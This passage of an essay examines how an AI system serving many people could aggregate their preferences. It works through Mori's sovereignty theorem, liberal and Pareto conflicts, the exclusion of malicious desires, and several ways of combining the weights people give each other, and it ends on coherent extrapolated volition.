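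Suppose Ann might buy a motorcycle, Bob might grow a beard, and neither likes the other's plan. Mori's first theorem then works as follows:

1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads means motorcycle and beard, and tails means neither. In the second, heads means only the motorcycle, and tails means only the beard. Ann has the same chance of a motorcycle in both tosses and Bob has the same chance of a beard, so by separability Ann is indifferent. Since Bob's chances are the same in both, sovereignty makes the collective ranking follow Ann, and it is indifferent too.
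2. As with the apple and the strawberry in Harsanyi's theorem, it follows that the collective value of the motorcycle and the beard together equals the value of the motorcycle alone plus the value of the beard alone, if we count "neither" as 0. With more people, we can change one person's outcome at a time and add up the changes in the same way.
3. Now keep Bob's outcome fixed. By sovereignty, the collective ranking orders all gambles over Ann's outcomes exactly as she does. As with her apple, this makes the motorcycle's collective value equal to Ann's personal utility for it times some positive weight. The same is true of Bob's beard.

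The collective utility is therefore *w* × *p*(Ann) + *v* × *p*(Bob), and the same argument gives a weighted sum of personal utilities for any number of people. Bob's dislike of motorcycles no longer appears in the formula. Other people's feelings can affect the result only by influencing the weights.

Sovereignty is only about choices that affect one person, but the theorem also covers choices that affect everybody. Mori accepts that people who want to count other-regarding desires in public decisions can read the theorem as an argument against such a strong form of sovereignty.

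The theorem also depends on which outcomes are possible. If three people must occupy three houses, nobody can move without displacing someone else. No two allocations differ in only one person's house, so sovereignty never applies, and the collective ranking need not depend on what anyone wants. The theorem holds again if there is a fourth house or if a house may be left empty, because people can then move one at a time. Separability can also fail, for example if a student's opinion of a school depends on who else goes there.

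Disagreements about probabilities also cause problems for sovereignty. Mori constructs a case in which two people compare the same two gambles, and each thinks the gambles differ only in their own chances. One prefers the first gamble and the other prefers the second, so the collective choice cannot defer to both. Mori therefore applies sovereignty only to gambles whose probabilities everyone agrees on.

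### How the Pareto condition leads the other way

Eden and Piacquadio (2025), in *The Ethical Mirror*, start from the Pareto condition instead and get almost the opposite result. They show that a collective ranking that respects this condition must closely mirror people's ethical views, which leaves little room for their personal utilities. For example, how much inequality people would accept among strangers tightly limits how much the collective ranking can allow. And if people are paternalistic about each other's choices, the collective ranking must be too.

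When utilities are added up, other people's views about what is good for you can outweigh your own. Suppose each of a million people puts a weight of 1 on their own consumption and 0.001 on every stranger's, judged by their own idea of what is good for the stranger. Your consumption then enters the sum with a weight of 1 through your personal utility and about 1,000 through other people's views. Weighting people's utilities unequally would mostly change whose views dominate. Your personal utility matters more if people care very little about strangers, and the two parts would be about equal if the weight on each stranger were one in a million instead of 0.001.

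The headscarf example shows why no ranking can satisfy both conditions. Suppose each of the eleven people has a private habit that is worth 1 to them and that each of the others minds by 0.2. Suppose also that we start with nobody having their habit and add the habits one at a time. Each addition changes only one person's life, and that person wants it, so by sovereignty each is an improvement. Eleven habits must therefore be better than none. But if everyone has their habit, each person gains 1 and loses 10 × 0.2 = 2. All eleven would prefer no habits, so by the Pareto condition none must be better than eleven. Amartya Sen published the first result of this kind in 1970.

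A weighted sum of total utilities satisfies the Pareto condition, so it cannot satisfy sovereignty for all of these people. It allows someone's habit only if that person's weight is more than a fifth of everyone else's combined, which means more than a sixth of the total. At most five people can have that much weight, so any choice of weights overrules at least six of the eleven about their own lives.

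A liberal need not defer to the eleven people's agreement, because each is willing to lose their own habit only to get rid of everyone else's. But giving up the Pareto condition would also let us override agreements that people make out of love. Suppose a parent gives their child's personal utility a weight of 3, and the child gives the parent's a weight of 0.2. The parent could give up 2 units of personal utility so that the child gains 1. The parent's total utility would change by −2 + 3 = +1, and the child's by 1 − 0.4 = +0.6. Both want this change and it affects nobody else, but it lowers the sum of personal utilities by 1, so ranking outcomes by that sum rules it out.

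Mori's theorem does not require equal weights, so the gift could be permitted if the child's weight were more than twice the parent's. But then either the child would count for more than a stranger or the parent would count for less than a stranger, and a machine that also serves strangers would use these weights in decisions that affect them too.

Another option is to do what everyone agrees on when there is agreement, and to use the sum of personal utilities when there isn't. This would permit the gift, but it can also go round in circles. Suppose that instead of giving to the child, the parent could lose 1 so that a stranger gains 0.5, and that the stranger cares only about themselves. There are now three options:

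| Option | Sum of personal utilities | Parent's total | Child's total | Stranger's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gift to the child | −1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Transfer to the stranger | −0.5 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The gift beats doing nothing because the parent and child want it and the stranger doesn't mind. People disagree about the other two comparisons, so the personal sum determines the results. Doing nothing beats the transfer and the transfer beats the gift, so every option loses to another one.

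Chang defends a more careful combination of the two ideas. Liberal principles protect a person when preferences conflict, but people can give up this protection. The Pareto condition therefore takes priority when everyone agrees. For example, the eleven neighbours could all agree to abandon their habits. Chang proposes such rules that rank all the options without cycles. The rules violate some other conditions that social choice theorists often impose, but Chang thinks those conditions are too restrictive.

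A machine could avoid part of the problem by using only personal utilities to decide what each person gets, and then letting people give things away. The parent could still make the gift without anyone's approval. This doesn't help with things people can't give away, such as a place in a medical trial.

### Can a rule drop malice and keep kindness?

Adding up personal utilities gives the wrong answer in the gift example because it leaves out love, and adding up total utilities gives the wrong answer in the headscarf example because it counts other people's objections. A rule that dropped only hostile desires might seem to solve both problems.

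In his 1977 essay "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour", Harsanyi proposed excluding sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the social sum but keeping altruism. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another. In his view, people with hostile desires remain members of the moral community, but without the hostile part of their personality. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests that designers of machines that serve human preferences could cautiously exclude such desires too.

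The obvious way to carry this out is to set every negative concern coefficient to zero. When people care about each other's total utilities, we have to do this before solving the equations for those utilities. Suppose Ann has a coefficient of −0.5 for Bob, and Bob has −0.5 for Carl. Solving the equations gives Ann a positive effect of 0.25 from Carl's personal utility, because Carl's good fortune upsets Bob, which pleases Ann. If we remove the negative coefficients only after solving, this 0.25 stays in the sum as if Ann wished Carl well.

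Even then, the sign of a coefficient is not a reliable test of malice. Russell observes that envy and pride have the same mathematical effect as ill will. Suppose Alice likes Bob and counts his personal utility at 0.2, but also minds being worse off than he is, at 0.3 times the difference between them. Her total utility is

*p*(Alice) + 0.2*p*(Bob) − 0.3[*p*(Bob) − *p*(Alice)] = 1.3*p*(Alice) − 0.1*p*(Bob).

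Her choices reveal only the combined effect of her affection and envy, which is a small negative weight on Bob's life. If we delete that negative term, we lose her affection for Bob along with her envy. We also leave her own life with a weight of 1.3, of which 0.3 comes from envy.

When Bob is better off than Alice, the same formula could describe her desires whether she envies him or sincerely dislikes inequality. We might tell which by asking what she would want if Bob were worse off. An egalitarian would want to help him, while an envious person might enjoy being ahead. But this test helps only if we have already decided that a desire for equality should count and a desire to be ahead should not.

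Punishment poses a similar problem. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes research with "money burning" games, in which people make others worse off even at a cost to themselves. The article distinguishes this spite from altruistic punishment, in which people pay to punish someone who has violated a social norm. How useful this distinction is depends on whether the norm is just. In a town whose norms forbid marriage between races, people who pay to punish a mixed couple would count as altruistic punishers.

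The four neighbours who think the headscarf oppresses its wearer are not hostile, so a rule about motives would count their desires. A rule about effects could exclude those desires because what the neighbours want would lower the woman's personal utility. But it would also exclude people's desire for a friend to stop taking heroin, at least if the friend's personal utility includes the desire for the drug.

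Another option is to exclude only preferences that deny people's equal worth. Chang discusses this proposal and the objection that some objectionable preferences don't deny anyone's worth. A person can believe that women should not do certain jobs without believing that women matter less than men. Partiality can also be compatible with equal worth, as in the town with two groups. Harsanyi later wanted to exclude all external preferences, including kind ones.

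Rules about signs or effects therefore can't fully determine which desires to remove or discount without a moral view about which reasons are acceptable. A simple view would be enough to exclude sadism and pure spite: we could refuse to count another person's loss as a benefit in itself, and few people would object. But we would still need to decide about envy, punishment and well-meaning interference, which are probably much more common than sadism.

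### Discounting desires about others

Discounting desires about others gives people some say in each other's lives while making it harder for them to take over, so it seems a reasonable compromise. But Chang points out that it does not rule out persecution. In the earlier example, an expulsion raised the sum only if there were more than 10,000 persecutors per victim. If the persecutors' desires count at a quarter of full strength, there must be more than 40,000.

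One could instead cap the total effect of other people's objections. If the neighbours can together subtract at most 0.5, the woman may wear her headscarf however many of them object. But suppose she could instead wear a hat, which is worth 0.6 to her and bothers nobody. The scarf is worth 1 to her but only 0.5 after the objections, so the collective choice is the hat. Discounting the ten neighbours' desires to a quarter has the same result. Under either rule she can wear the scarf if the only alternative is a bare head, but only a complete discount would guarantee her a free choice between the scarf and the hat.

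Whether this is acceptable depends on how much one values sovereignty. Someone who thinks neighbours should have a small say might not mind that neighbours can tip a close decision, but would mind more if there were many of them, since without a cap even very small influences add up.

The alternative is to discount by kind. The most natural version counts only personal desires in private matters, such as what to wear, but also counts desires about others in public matters, such as taxes and swimming pools. But Mori's theorem rules this out if the collective ranking obeys expected utility theory, people's preferences are separable, and the possible outcomes allow changes to one person's situation alone. Under these conditions, a ranking that always follows people's own preferences in private matters must be a weighted sum of personal utilities in public matters too.

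The eleven neighbours illustrate the problem. If they treat each habit as a private matter, they allow every habit, one after another. If somebody then proposes a general ban, it looks like a public matter because it affects everyone, and they all vote for it. The next day the first person asks to have their habit back, since this is a private matter again.

A real group might handle this by separating the two kinds of decision, as constitutions do when they protect some choices from majorities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a similarly flexible approach for AI, choosing the procedure that best meets the relevant standards in practice rather than turning one moral standard directly into a formula. That seems sensible, but somebody then has to decide which matters are private, and the people who lose influence will have reason to dispute that decision.

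### People who live for others

Counting only personal desires gives its oddest results for people who care mostly about others. Suppose a nurse puts a tenth of her weight on her own life and the rest on her patients' lives. Her hospital can buy either a holiday that adds 1 to her personal utility or equipment that adds 0.5 to her patients'. She much prefers the equipment, by 0.45 to 0.1, but the holiday produces the higher sum of personal utilities, by 1 to 0.5. Choosing the holiday may be fair, because it counts her life equally with everyone else's, but it goes against her own preference.

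We could instead leave her personal utility on the scale of her own preferences, where the holiday is worth only 0.1. The machine would then buy the equipment. But because she is devoted to her patients, it would also give her own interests a tenth of the weight of a selfish person's in every other decision, including those that don't affect her patients, and the patients would gain no influence as a result.

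Saying that the nurse is better off with the equipment because she wants it leads to a problem that the philosopher Mark Overvold identified in *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice* (1980). Suppose someone knowingly and willingly gives up their life to save a stranger. If people do what they most want, and getting what they most want makes them better off, then this person has not sacrificed anything, and nobody who understood what they were doing could ever sacrifice their own interests.

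Overvold's remedy was to count a desire towards a person's own good only if the thing desired could not happen unless the person existed at the time. The stranger can survive without the rescuer, so the rescuer's desire for the stranger to survive doesn't count, and the rescuer does lose by dying. This gives personal utility a clearer meaning and explains how the nurse can choose the equipment and still be worse off herself. But a collective sum need not ignore what she wants for her patients, because it could add up what people want rather than what is good for them.

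The restriction also doesn't cleanly separate selfish desires from desires about others. The nurse's desire that her patients recover fails the test, but a desire to be the person who cured them passes it. So does a bigot's desire to live in a town without immigrants, since he can't live there unless he exists. Chang notes a similar gap in Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences. Dworkin defined a personal preference as a preference for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, but did not say what counts as a good. If getting one's way about other people's lives is a good, every external preference is also a personal one.

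A narrower definition might count only a person's own experiences and possessions, but this would leave out much of what people want from life. Harsanyi's list of the basic desires that human beings share includes mutual love, true friendship and being a good parent. These desires are about one's own life, and it would be strange to exclude them from personal utility. But a person who wants to be a good parent wants their child's life to go well, so counting the desire to be a good parent as personal puts some of the parent's concern for the child back into *p*.

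## Can the weights people give each other set everyone's weight?

As *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) observes, Harsanyi did not identify the weights in his sum of utilities, and Mori's sovereignty theorem does not identify the weights on personal utilities either. People's concern for one another can still influence the weights, so perhaps it could determine them.

Mori points out that people already compare each other's gains whenever their actions affect several others. Someone who donates to one charity rather than another, or supports a policy with winners and losers, has implicitly weighed the effects on some people against the effects on others. If we could combine everyone's comparisons, the weights would come from the group rather than from a designer.

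Suppose Ann's and Bob's personal utilities are already on a fixed common scale, and each person has one unit of weight to divide between the two. Ann gives 0.5 to each. Bob gives 0.99 to his own and 0.01 to Ann's. How much should Bob's personal utility count compared with Ann's?

### Three ways to combine the weights

The simplest method is to average the weights that each person receives. Ann receives 0.5 from herself and 0.01 from Bob, for an average of 0.255. Bob receives 0.5 from Ann and 0.99 from himself, for an average of 0.745. Bob's weight is therefore about 2.9 times Ann's.

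We could instead combine the ratios. Ann thinks the two lives should count 1 to 1, and Bob thinks 1 to 99. Ordinary averaging works badly here because the answer depends on which way up we write the ratios. The average of 1 and 99 is 50, so Bob would count 50 times as much as Ann. The other way up, the average of 1 and 1/99 is about 0.505, so Bob would count only about twice as much. The geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root, gives the same answer either way. Here it is √(1 × 99), so Bob would count about 10 times as much as Ann.

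Both methods give Ann and Bob an equal say in setting the weights. But if the weights show how much each person should count, perhaps they should also determine how much each person's view about the weights counts. Repeated weighting follows this idea. After the first round of averaging, Ann has a share of 0.255 and Bob has 0.745. In the next round, their views count in those proportions, so Ann's share becomes 0.255 × 0.5 + 0.745 × 0.01, or about 0.135. It then falls to 0.076 and, whatever the starting shares, settles at 1/51, where Bob counts 50 times as much as Ann.

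The same two opinions can therefore make Bob count 3, 10 or 50 times as much as Ann. If Bob gave Ann 0.001 instead of 0.01, the numbers would be 3, 32 and 500. Averaging limits what Bob can gain by being selfish, because he can receive at most all of his own weight and half of Ann's.

In large groups, the geometric mean limits a selfish person's influence even more. Suppose 999 people in a population of 1,000 divide their weight equally among everyone, while one person keeps 0.99 of theirs and spreads the rest equally over the others. The selfish person counts about twice as much as anyone else under averaging, but only about 1% more under the geometric mean, because taking the thousandth root nearly removes the effect of one person's extreme weights. Under repeated weighting, the selfish person counts about 100 times as much as anyone else, because in each round they receive a little weight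 from everyone else and pass on only 1% of their own.

### When repeated weighting has one answer

Repeated weighting comes from models of how opinions spread. John French used a version in 1956 to describe power within groups. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot developed it as a model of how people reach agreement, in which they repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of their own and other people's. The philosophers Lehrer and Wagner (1981), in *Convergence to Consensus*, obtained a group's consensus by repeatedly multiplying a table of such weights by itself. If the process works, all the rows of the table become the same, so people agree both on the question and on how much each of them counts.

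*The DeGroot Learning Model* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives an example with three people. Person 1 divides their weight equally among all three. Person 2 keeps half and gives half to person 1. Person 3 keeps three quarters and gives a quarter to person 2. The final weights are 3/11, 4/11 and 4/11. Person 1 receives a third of their own 3/11, which is 1/11, and half of person 2's 4/11, which is 2/11, for a total of 3/11. Person 3 gives person 1 nothing directly, but contributes indirectly by caring about person 2, who cares about person 1.

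Two conditions guarantee that this process settles on one set of weights. First, a chain of positive weights must lead from each person to every other. Second, the weights must not move in a regular cycle, which they won't if at least one person keeps some weight for themselves. Wolitzky gives an example where the second condition fails. One person gives half their weight to each of two others, who both give all of theirs back. If the first person starts with all the weight, it moves to the other two, then back to the first person, and so on for ever.

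The cycle is a fairly minor problem. There is still exactly one stable set of weights, with 1/2 for the first person and 1/4 for each of the others, and we can find it by solving the equations or by moving the weights only part of the way in each round. A missing chain is more serious. If two families care only about their own members, any division of weight between the families is stable, so nothing determines how much one should count relative to the other.

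If concern runs in only one direction, there is one answer, but it leaves some people with no weight. Suppose Bob gives Ann 0 instead of 0.01. Ann gives away half of her share in each round and gets nothing back, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 and on toward zero. In a group of any size, if everyone else cares about one perfectly selfish person, directly or through others, that person ends up with all the weight. With two perfectly selfish people, the equations don't determine how to divide the weight between them.

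Less extreme imbalances also matter. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied when people who average each other's opinions will learn the truth. They may fail to learn it if one group receives much more attention than it gives, because that group's mistakes have too much influence. If all ties are mutual and everyone pays equal attention to each of their neighbours, a person's influence is proportional to their number of neighbours. If we use the same process to set weights, someone with twenty friends counts twenty times as much as someone with one.

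Everyone has equal influence exactly when the weights each person receives, including the weight they give themselves, add up to 1. Averaging gives equal weights under the same condition, but when the condition isn't met, the two methods can give very different results.

### Caring about someone without deferring to them

Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, think it is hard to say why Ann should go through more than one round of averaging when the disagreement is about facts. Suppose managers are estimating next year's sales. Once they have taken each other's estimates into account, averaging again uses the same evidence twice. It also rewards stubborn managers, who barely move and so pull everyone else towards their own estimates.

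They think the process makes more sense for preferences, where the weights can represent how much people care about each other's preferences. If friends want to agree on a restaurant, they still want to agree after the first round. A friend who keeps insisting on Thai food may love it or rarely get to eat it. As the process repeats, the others discover how strong this preference is and can take it into account.

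Martini and colleagues consider the objection that this amounts to a "covert dictatorship" by whoever reserves the most weight for themselves. They reply with the example of a vegan who will eat only at certain restaurants. We could describe the vegan as having a very strong preference or as being unwilling to compromise for friends, and Martini and colleagues think no evidence could show which description is right. Either way, the friends accommodate the vegan because they care about the vegan.

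This may be true of one dinner, but more evidence could separate the two descriptions. Someone who cares strongly about vegan food will also give up other things for it when eating alone, whereas someone who doesn't care about their friends will also refuse to compromise about films and holidays. The distinction matters for Ann and Bob because their personal utilities are already on a common scale, so Bob's personal utility reflects how strongly he wants something. Giving him 50 times Ann's weight because he keeps 0.99 for himself rewards him for not caring about Ann.

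Repeated weighting also uses one number for two attitudes. Ann gives Bob 0.5 because she thinks his life matters as much as hers. In the second round, the same 0.5 means she gives Bob's opinion about how much her life matters as much weight as her own. But she may care about Bob without accepting that opinion. Parents can care as much about a child's life as about their own without letting the child decide how much everyone else in the family counts.

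Martini and colleagues also say that their defence assumes genuine consensus is desirable. That assumption is reasonable for friends choosing a restaurant, because they have to spend the evening together. It is less clear why strangers who share a hospital or a tax system should have to agree about how much each of them matters.

### Why the geometric mean?

Mori's second theorem shows that three conditions together require the geometric mean. It assumes that all members of a group give each other positive weight and respect what each person wants for their own life, including which risks that person would take. The second assumption is strong. It excludes the neighbours who object to the headscarf, and Mori mentions evidence that people often take fewer risks when making health decisions for others than for themselves.

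The conditions are:

- **Independence of outside concerns.** When a choice affects only some members of the group, the collective ranking depends only on everyone's preferences about what happens to those members.
- **Unanimity.** If everyone has exactly the same preferences, the collective ranking has them too.
- **Anonymity.** It doesn't matter who holds which preferences.

In the earlier example, Carl's love for Dora reduced Ann's advantage over Bob, so relative utilitarianism violates the independence condition. Under anonymity, Bob's high regard for himself counts exactly as much as a stranger's equally high regard for him would.

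The proof uses rates of exchange between people's gains. If the group values a gain for Ann at twice a gain for Bob, and the gain for Bob at three times a gain for Carl, it must value Ann's gain at six times Carl's. Each member's own rates multiply in the same way. Each group rate depends only on the members' rates for the same two people, by the independence condition. So any method of combining the members' rates must give the same result whether we multiply the rates before or after combining them.

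Now suppose that all *n* members value two people's gains equally, so everyone's rate is 1, and one member then multiplies their rate by *c*. This multiplies the group's rate by some number *g*. By anonymity, *g* is the same whichever member makes the change. If every member makes it, the group's rate is multiplied by *gⁿ*. Everyone's rate is now *c*, so by unanimity the group's rate is *c* too. Therefore *gⁿ* = *c*, so *g* is the *n*th root of *c*, and the group's rate is the geometric mean of the members' rates.

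The argument requires a third person with something at stake. With only Ann and Bob, there is just one rate to combine, so there is no product of rates to keep consistent. The three conditions then allow many other rules, including the ordinary averages of ratios that made Bob count 50 times or twice as much as Ann. We can still use the geometric mean for two people, but Mori's theorem doesn't require it.

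Another advantage of the geometric mean, Mori notes, is that nobody can manipulate it by gerrymandering. If we divide people into regions, combine the weights within each region, and then combine the regional results according to population, the outcome doesn't depend on where we drew the boundaries.

### Which rules depend on the scale?

Without a common scale for utility, Ann's equal division of weight means very little. Suppose we measure her personal utility in units a tenth as large. Her utility numbers become ten times as big, so the weights on them must shrink to a tenth to represent the same preferences. Ann's weights are now 0.05 for herself and 0.5 for Bob, while Bob's are 0.001 for Ann and 0.99 for himself.

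Averaging and repeated weighting require each person's weights to sum to 1, so we have to rescale them. Ann's weights become about 0.09 and 0.91, and Bob's become about 0.001 and 0.999. If we then apply the two rules and convert the results back to the old units, we get different answers from before. The table below shows how much Bob's life counts relative to Ann's in each case.

| Rule | Original case | Smaller units for Ann | Bob gives Ann nothing |
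|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 2.9 times | 2.1 times | 3 times |
| Geometric mean | 10 times | 10 times | Ann has no weight |
| Repeated weighting | 50 times | 90 times | Ann has no weight |

(Mori's theorem excludes weights of zero, so the last entry for the geometric mean just applies the formula anyway.)

We could average the weights without making them sum to 1. The result would no longer depend on the units for Ann's personal utility, but it would depend on the overall size of each person's weights. For example, multiplying both of Bob's weights by 100 doesn't change his preferences, but it makes him count 66 times as much as Ann.

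The geometric mean avoids both problems. If we change Ann's units, all the weights on her change by the same factor, and so does their geometric mean, which cancels the change in her utility numbers. If Bob multiplies all his weights by some number, everyone's collective weight changes by the same factor, which doesn't affect any ranking.

This is an advantage, because putting people's gains on a common scale already involves comparing them. Averaging and repeated weighting therefore assume some of the comparisons they are meant to produce. The geometric mean needs only the trade-offs people would make between others. For example, if someone is indifferent between a sure gain for Carl and a 50% chance of a particular gain for Ann, they value Ann's gain at twice Carl's. These judgements could still be wrong. If everyone underestimates how much Ann's illness bothers her, the collective weights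 will reflect the mistake.

### Overruling everyone

The geometric mean can reject a change that everyone wants. In an example from Mori, three people care about each other's personal utilities, but persons 2 and 3 care much less about each other than about anyone else. Suppose a change lowers person 1's personal utility by 1.05 and raises those of persons 2 and 3 by 1 each.

| | Weight on person 1 | Weight on person 2 | Weight on person 3 | Value of the change |
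|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's view | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.95 |
| Person 2's view | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | +0.075 |
| Person 3's view | 1 | 1/8 | 1 | +0.075 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −0.05 |

All three want the change, including person 1, the only one it makes worse off, but its collective score is negative. A geometric mean is lower than an ordinary average whenever the numbers differ, so a person gets less weight when others disagree about how much that person matters. Everyone agrees about person 1, but not about persons 2 and 3. With ordinary averages, persons 2 and 3 would each have a weight of about 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the change would score +0.37.

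Adding up total utilities gives the geometric weights only if we weight those of persons 2 and 3 at 4/7 each and that of person 1, the only one who values all three equally, at −1/7.

Mori accepts that the Pareto condition must be given up. But giving it up seems harder to defend in this example, where nobody objects to anyone else's habits, as the eleven neighbours did, or values another person's life above their own. The rule goes against everyone's preferences here because persons 2 and 3 value each other less than person 1 values them both.

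For two people, the geometric mean cannot do this, because its ratio always lies between their own ratios. Averaging never does it in a group of any size, because it gives the same ranking as adding up total utilities. Repeated weighting also respects unanimous agreement when everyone's final weight is positive. To see this, give Ann's total utility a weight of 1 and Bob's a weight of 50:

(0.5*p*₁ + 0.5*p*₂) + 50(0.01*p*₁ + 0.99*p*₂) = *p*₁ + 50*p*₂.

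With these weights, adding total utilities gives the same result as adding personal utilities, so any change they both want raises the sum. This consistency is attractive, but here it comes from making Ann almost irrelevant.

### Correcting each other's desires

People may disagree about which desires should count, as well as how much weight each person deserves. In *Aggregating Wrong Preferences*, Segal and Zhou (2026) consider people who refuse to add their own preferences to ones they think are wrong, for instance because satisfying them would be immoral or harm others. These people may still be willing to compromise with those who think society should accept those preferences. Each person can therefore make their own corrected version of everybody's preferences, and society can combine these versions instead of having one authority correct everyone's desires.

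Segal and Zhou describe two ways to do this. In the first, each person combines their corrected versions of everyone's preferences into a view about what society should do, and society then combines these views. In the second, society combines everyone's versions of Ann's preferences, then everyone's versions of Bob's, and so on, before combining the results into one ranking.

In the headscarf example, wearing the scarf is worth 1 to the woman, and each of her ten neighbours minds by 0.2. Suppose everybody counts the woman's own desire, but they disagree about which objections should count. The woman counts none. The four neighbours who wish her well each count all four of their group's objections, but not those of the six who dislike her religion. The six each count all ten. If we first add up the desires as each person weights them, the scarf scores 1 by the woman's weights, 1 − 0.8 = 0.2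 by the weights of each of the four, and 1 − 2 = −1 by the weights of each of the six. The average is −4.2/11, or about −0.38.

We can also start with the desires. Six of the eleven people accept each hostile objection, so it counts for 0.2 × 6/11, or about 0.11. Ten of the eleven accept each well-meaning objection, so it counts for about 0.18. The total is again −0.38.

Segal and Zhou prove that if the two orders always give the same ranking, the rule must be a sum of functions of the corrected utilities. This excludes many mixtures of adding and multiplying. Suppose Ann's corrected versions of two people's utilities are 4 and 1, while Bob's are 1 and 4. If we add Ann's two numbers, add Bob's, and then take the geometric mean of the totals, the score is 5. If we first take the geometric mean of Ann's and Bob's versions of each utility and then add, the score is 4. Another option, for which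 all four numbers are 2.2, would score 4.4 either way, so it loses under the first order and wins under the second. Mori's rule similarly takes geometric means of people's weights and then adds utilities, whereas averaging the weights gives the same result in either order.

A sum of functions of people's utilities can still take different forms. We could add the utilities themselves, or add their square roots, which gives extra importance to people who are badly off. We could also add their logarithms, which amounts to multiplying the utilities. Agreement between the two orders also doesn't protect anyone from prejudice. The headscarf loses in both because the people who dislike the woman's religion help decide whether their dislike should count.

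### Prejudice and people nobody cares about

The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Eigenmorality*, applies the mathematics of repeated weighting to a different circular definition, in which a moral person is someone who cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. Google's original method for ranking web pages solved a similar problem, since a page was important if other important pages linked to it. Aaronson imagines that 98% of people are nice to each other and cruel to the other 2%, who are nice to each other and cruel in return. By this calculation, the 98% are almost perfectly good and the 2% almost perfectly evil, even though the two groups behave the same way.

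The weights people give each other have the same problem. Suppose 98 people belong to one group and two to another, and everyone gives members of the other group a tenth of the weight they give members of their own. A majority member then counts about 3.8 times as much as a minority member under averaging, 9.1 times as much under the geometric mean, and 8.3 times as much under repeated weighting. If the two minority members became impartial, these figures would rise to 8.5, 9.5 and 9.8. The geometric mean limits the influence of one person with extreme views, but it does not protect against a prejudice that most people share.

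If the majority were hostile, the rules wouldn't apply, because none of them allows negative weights. Someone would first have to decide what to use in place of the negative weights. Aaronson describes two versions of the moral score. The lowest possible score for how one player treats another is 0 in the first version and −1 in the second, so in the second, players gain credit for punishing bad ones. Aaronson's student Tyler Singer-Clark tested both on computer programs that repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with each other. A program that always cooperated ranked first in the first version and below the median in the second. Aaronson concludes that choosing the measure is itself a moral judgement.

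Mori accepts that prejudice is a serious concern, but notes that relative utilitarianism would inherit people's prejudices too. Mori also suggests reading the geometric mean as a description of how political systems compare people's interests, rather than a recommendation. The danger of prejudice then helps explain why countries have constitutions and courts, which respond less directly to what people want and can protect unpopular groups. This is a sensible response, but some of the protection then has to come from outside the weights people give each other.

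Under averaging, a person nobody else cares about has only the weight they keep for themselves. They count as much as the average person if they keep all of it, and half as much if they give half to others. Under repeated weighting, they end up with no weight if they give any away.

Mori's theorem avoids this case by assuming that everyone cares at least slightly about everyone else, but this doesn't help much if the amounts are tiny. Suppose nine people value a hermit's life at a thousandth of anyone else's, while the hermit values all ten lives equally. Under the geometric mean, the hermit's life counts for about 1/500 as much as anyone else's. Even one person's indifference can matter in a small group. In Wolitzky's example, person 3 gives no weight to person 1, and person 2 gives no weight to person 3. If we changed these zeros to a thousandth, the geometric mean would make person 2 count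 five or six times as much as either of the others.

A designer could guarantee everyone a minimum weight by dividing some of the weight equally in each round of repeated weighting. In the original case, Bob would then count 34 times as much as Ann if 1% is divided equally and 6 times as much if 15% is, instead of 50 times. With 15%, he counts less than 7 times as much even if he gives her no weight, and there is always exactly one set of final weights. Ann and Bob are unlikely to agree on the percentage, because a higher one brings the result closer to the equal weights that Ann wants, and Bob does best if it is zero.

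## Does idealising people's desires remove the problem?

Bob might stop giving himself 99 times as much weight as Ann if he knew more about her and thought harder about his reasons. Spite, prejudice and one-sided devotion cause many of the difficulties in adding up desires. If these were all mistakes, a machine could avoid those difficulties by working out what each person would want on reflection and adding that up instead.

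### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, would have a superintelligent system predict what the people now alive would want after four changes:

- **They know more.** Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense he wants box B.
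- **They think faster.** Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would prefer a simpler plan after another week's thought.
- **They are more the people they wish they were.** Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes one day to hate nobody.
- **They have grown up further together.** The prediction includes how people would influence each other, because nobody's values develop in a padded cell.

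The system then acts only where the results cohere, meaning that many people's extrapolated desires strongly agree and few people's strongly disagree. A strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity could cancel a weak and confused preference of 60%. A desire has less influence if it is hard to predict or muddled. Yudkowsky's example of muddle is someone who wouldn't want a banana if they got one, but would complain if they didn't. The desire for one's own life to go badly looks like an extreme case of muddle, so under CEV it would presumably lose influence instead of breaking the calculation.

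Preventing something also requires less agreement than bringing it about. This rule protects people from grand schemes, but not necessarily from neighbours who object to their wearing a headscarf, because those neighbours also want to prevent something.

Yudkowsky offered no formula for coherence and considered even these rules provisional. He meant CEV as a starting point. The system would work out what procedure people want it to follow and then perhaps replace itself. His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, suggests a parliament in which each person has limited influence to use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed such a parliament for people who are unsure which moral theory is right.

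In the parliament, a small number of vegans could protect animals, because few others would care enough about hurting animals to use much of their influence on it. But the vegans would then have less influence over everything else, which Yudkowsky thinks is fair. So caring about others uses up influence, as it did for Sarah's admirer under relative utilitarianism.

### Does better information remove spite?

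Yudkowsky gives one reason to hope that love will count for more than hatred. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast who hate each other want opposite things, so their wishes cancel out, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both men loved everyone.

In the linear model, this works only if the two sides are equally strong. Suppose two groups of 50 people each have a coefficient of −0.01 for the personal utility of every member of the other group. Everyone's social weight falls from 1 to 0.5, which changes no rankings. But if the groups have 90 and 10 members, each majority member's weight is 0.9 and each minority member's is 0.1. The model adds up hatred of a minority in the same way as love, so it matters whether reflection would remove that hatred.

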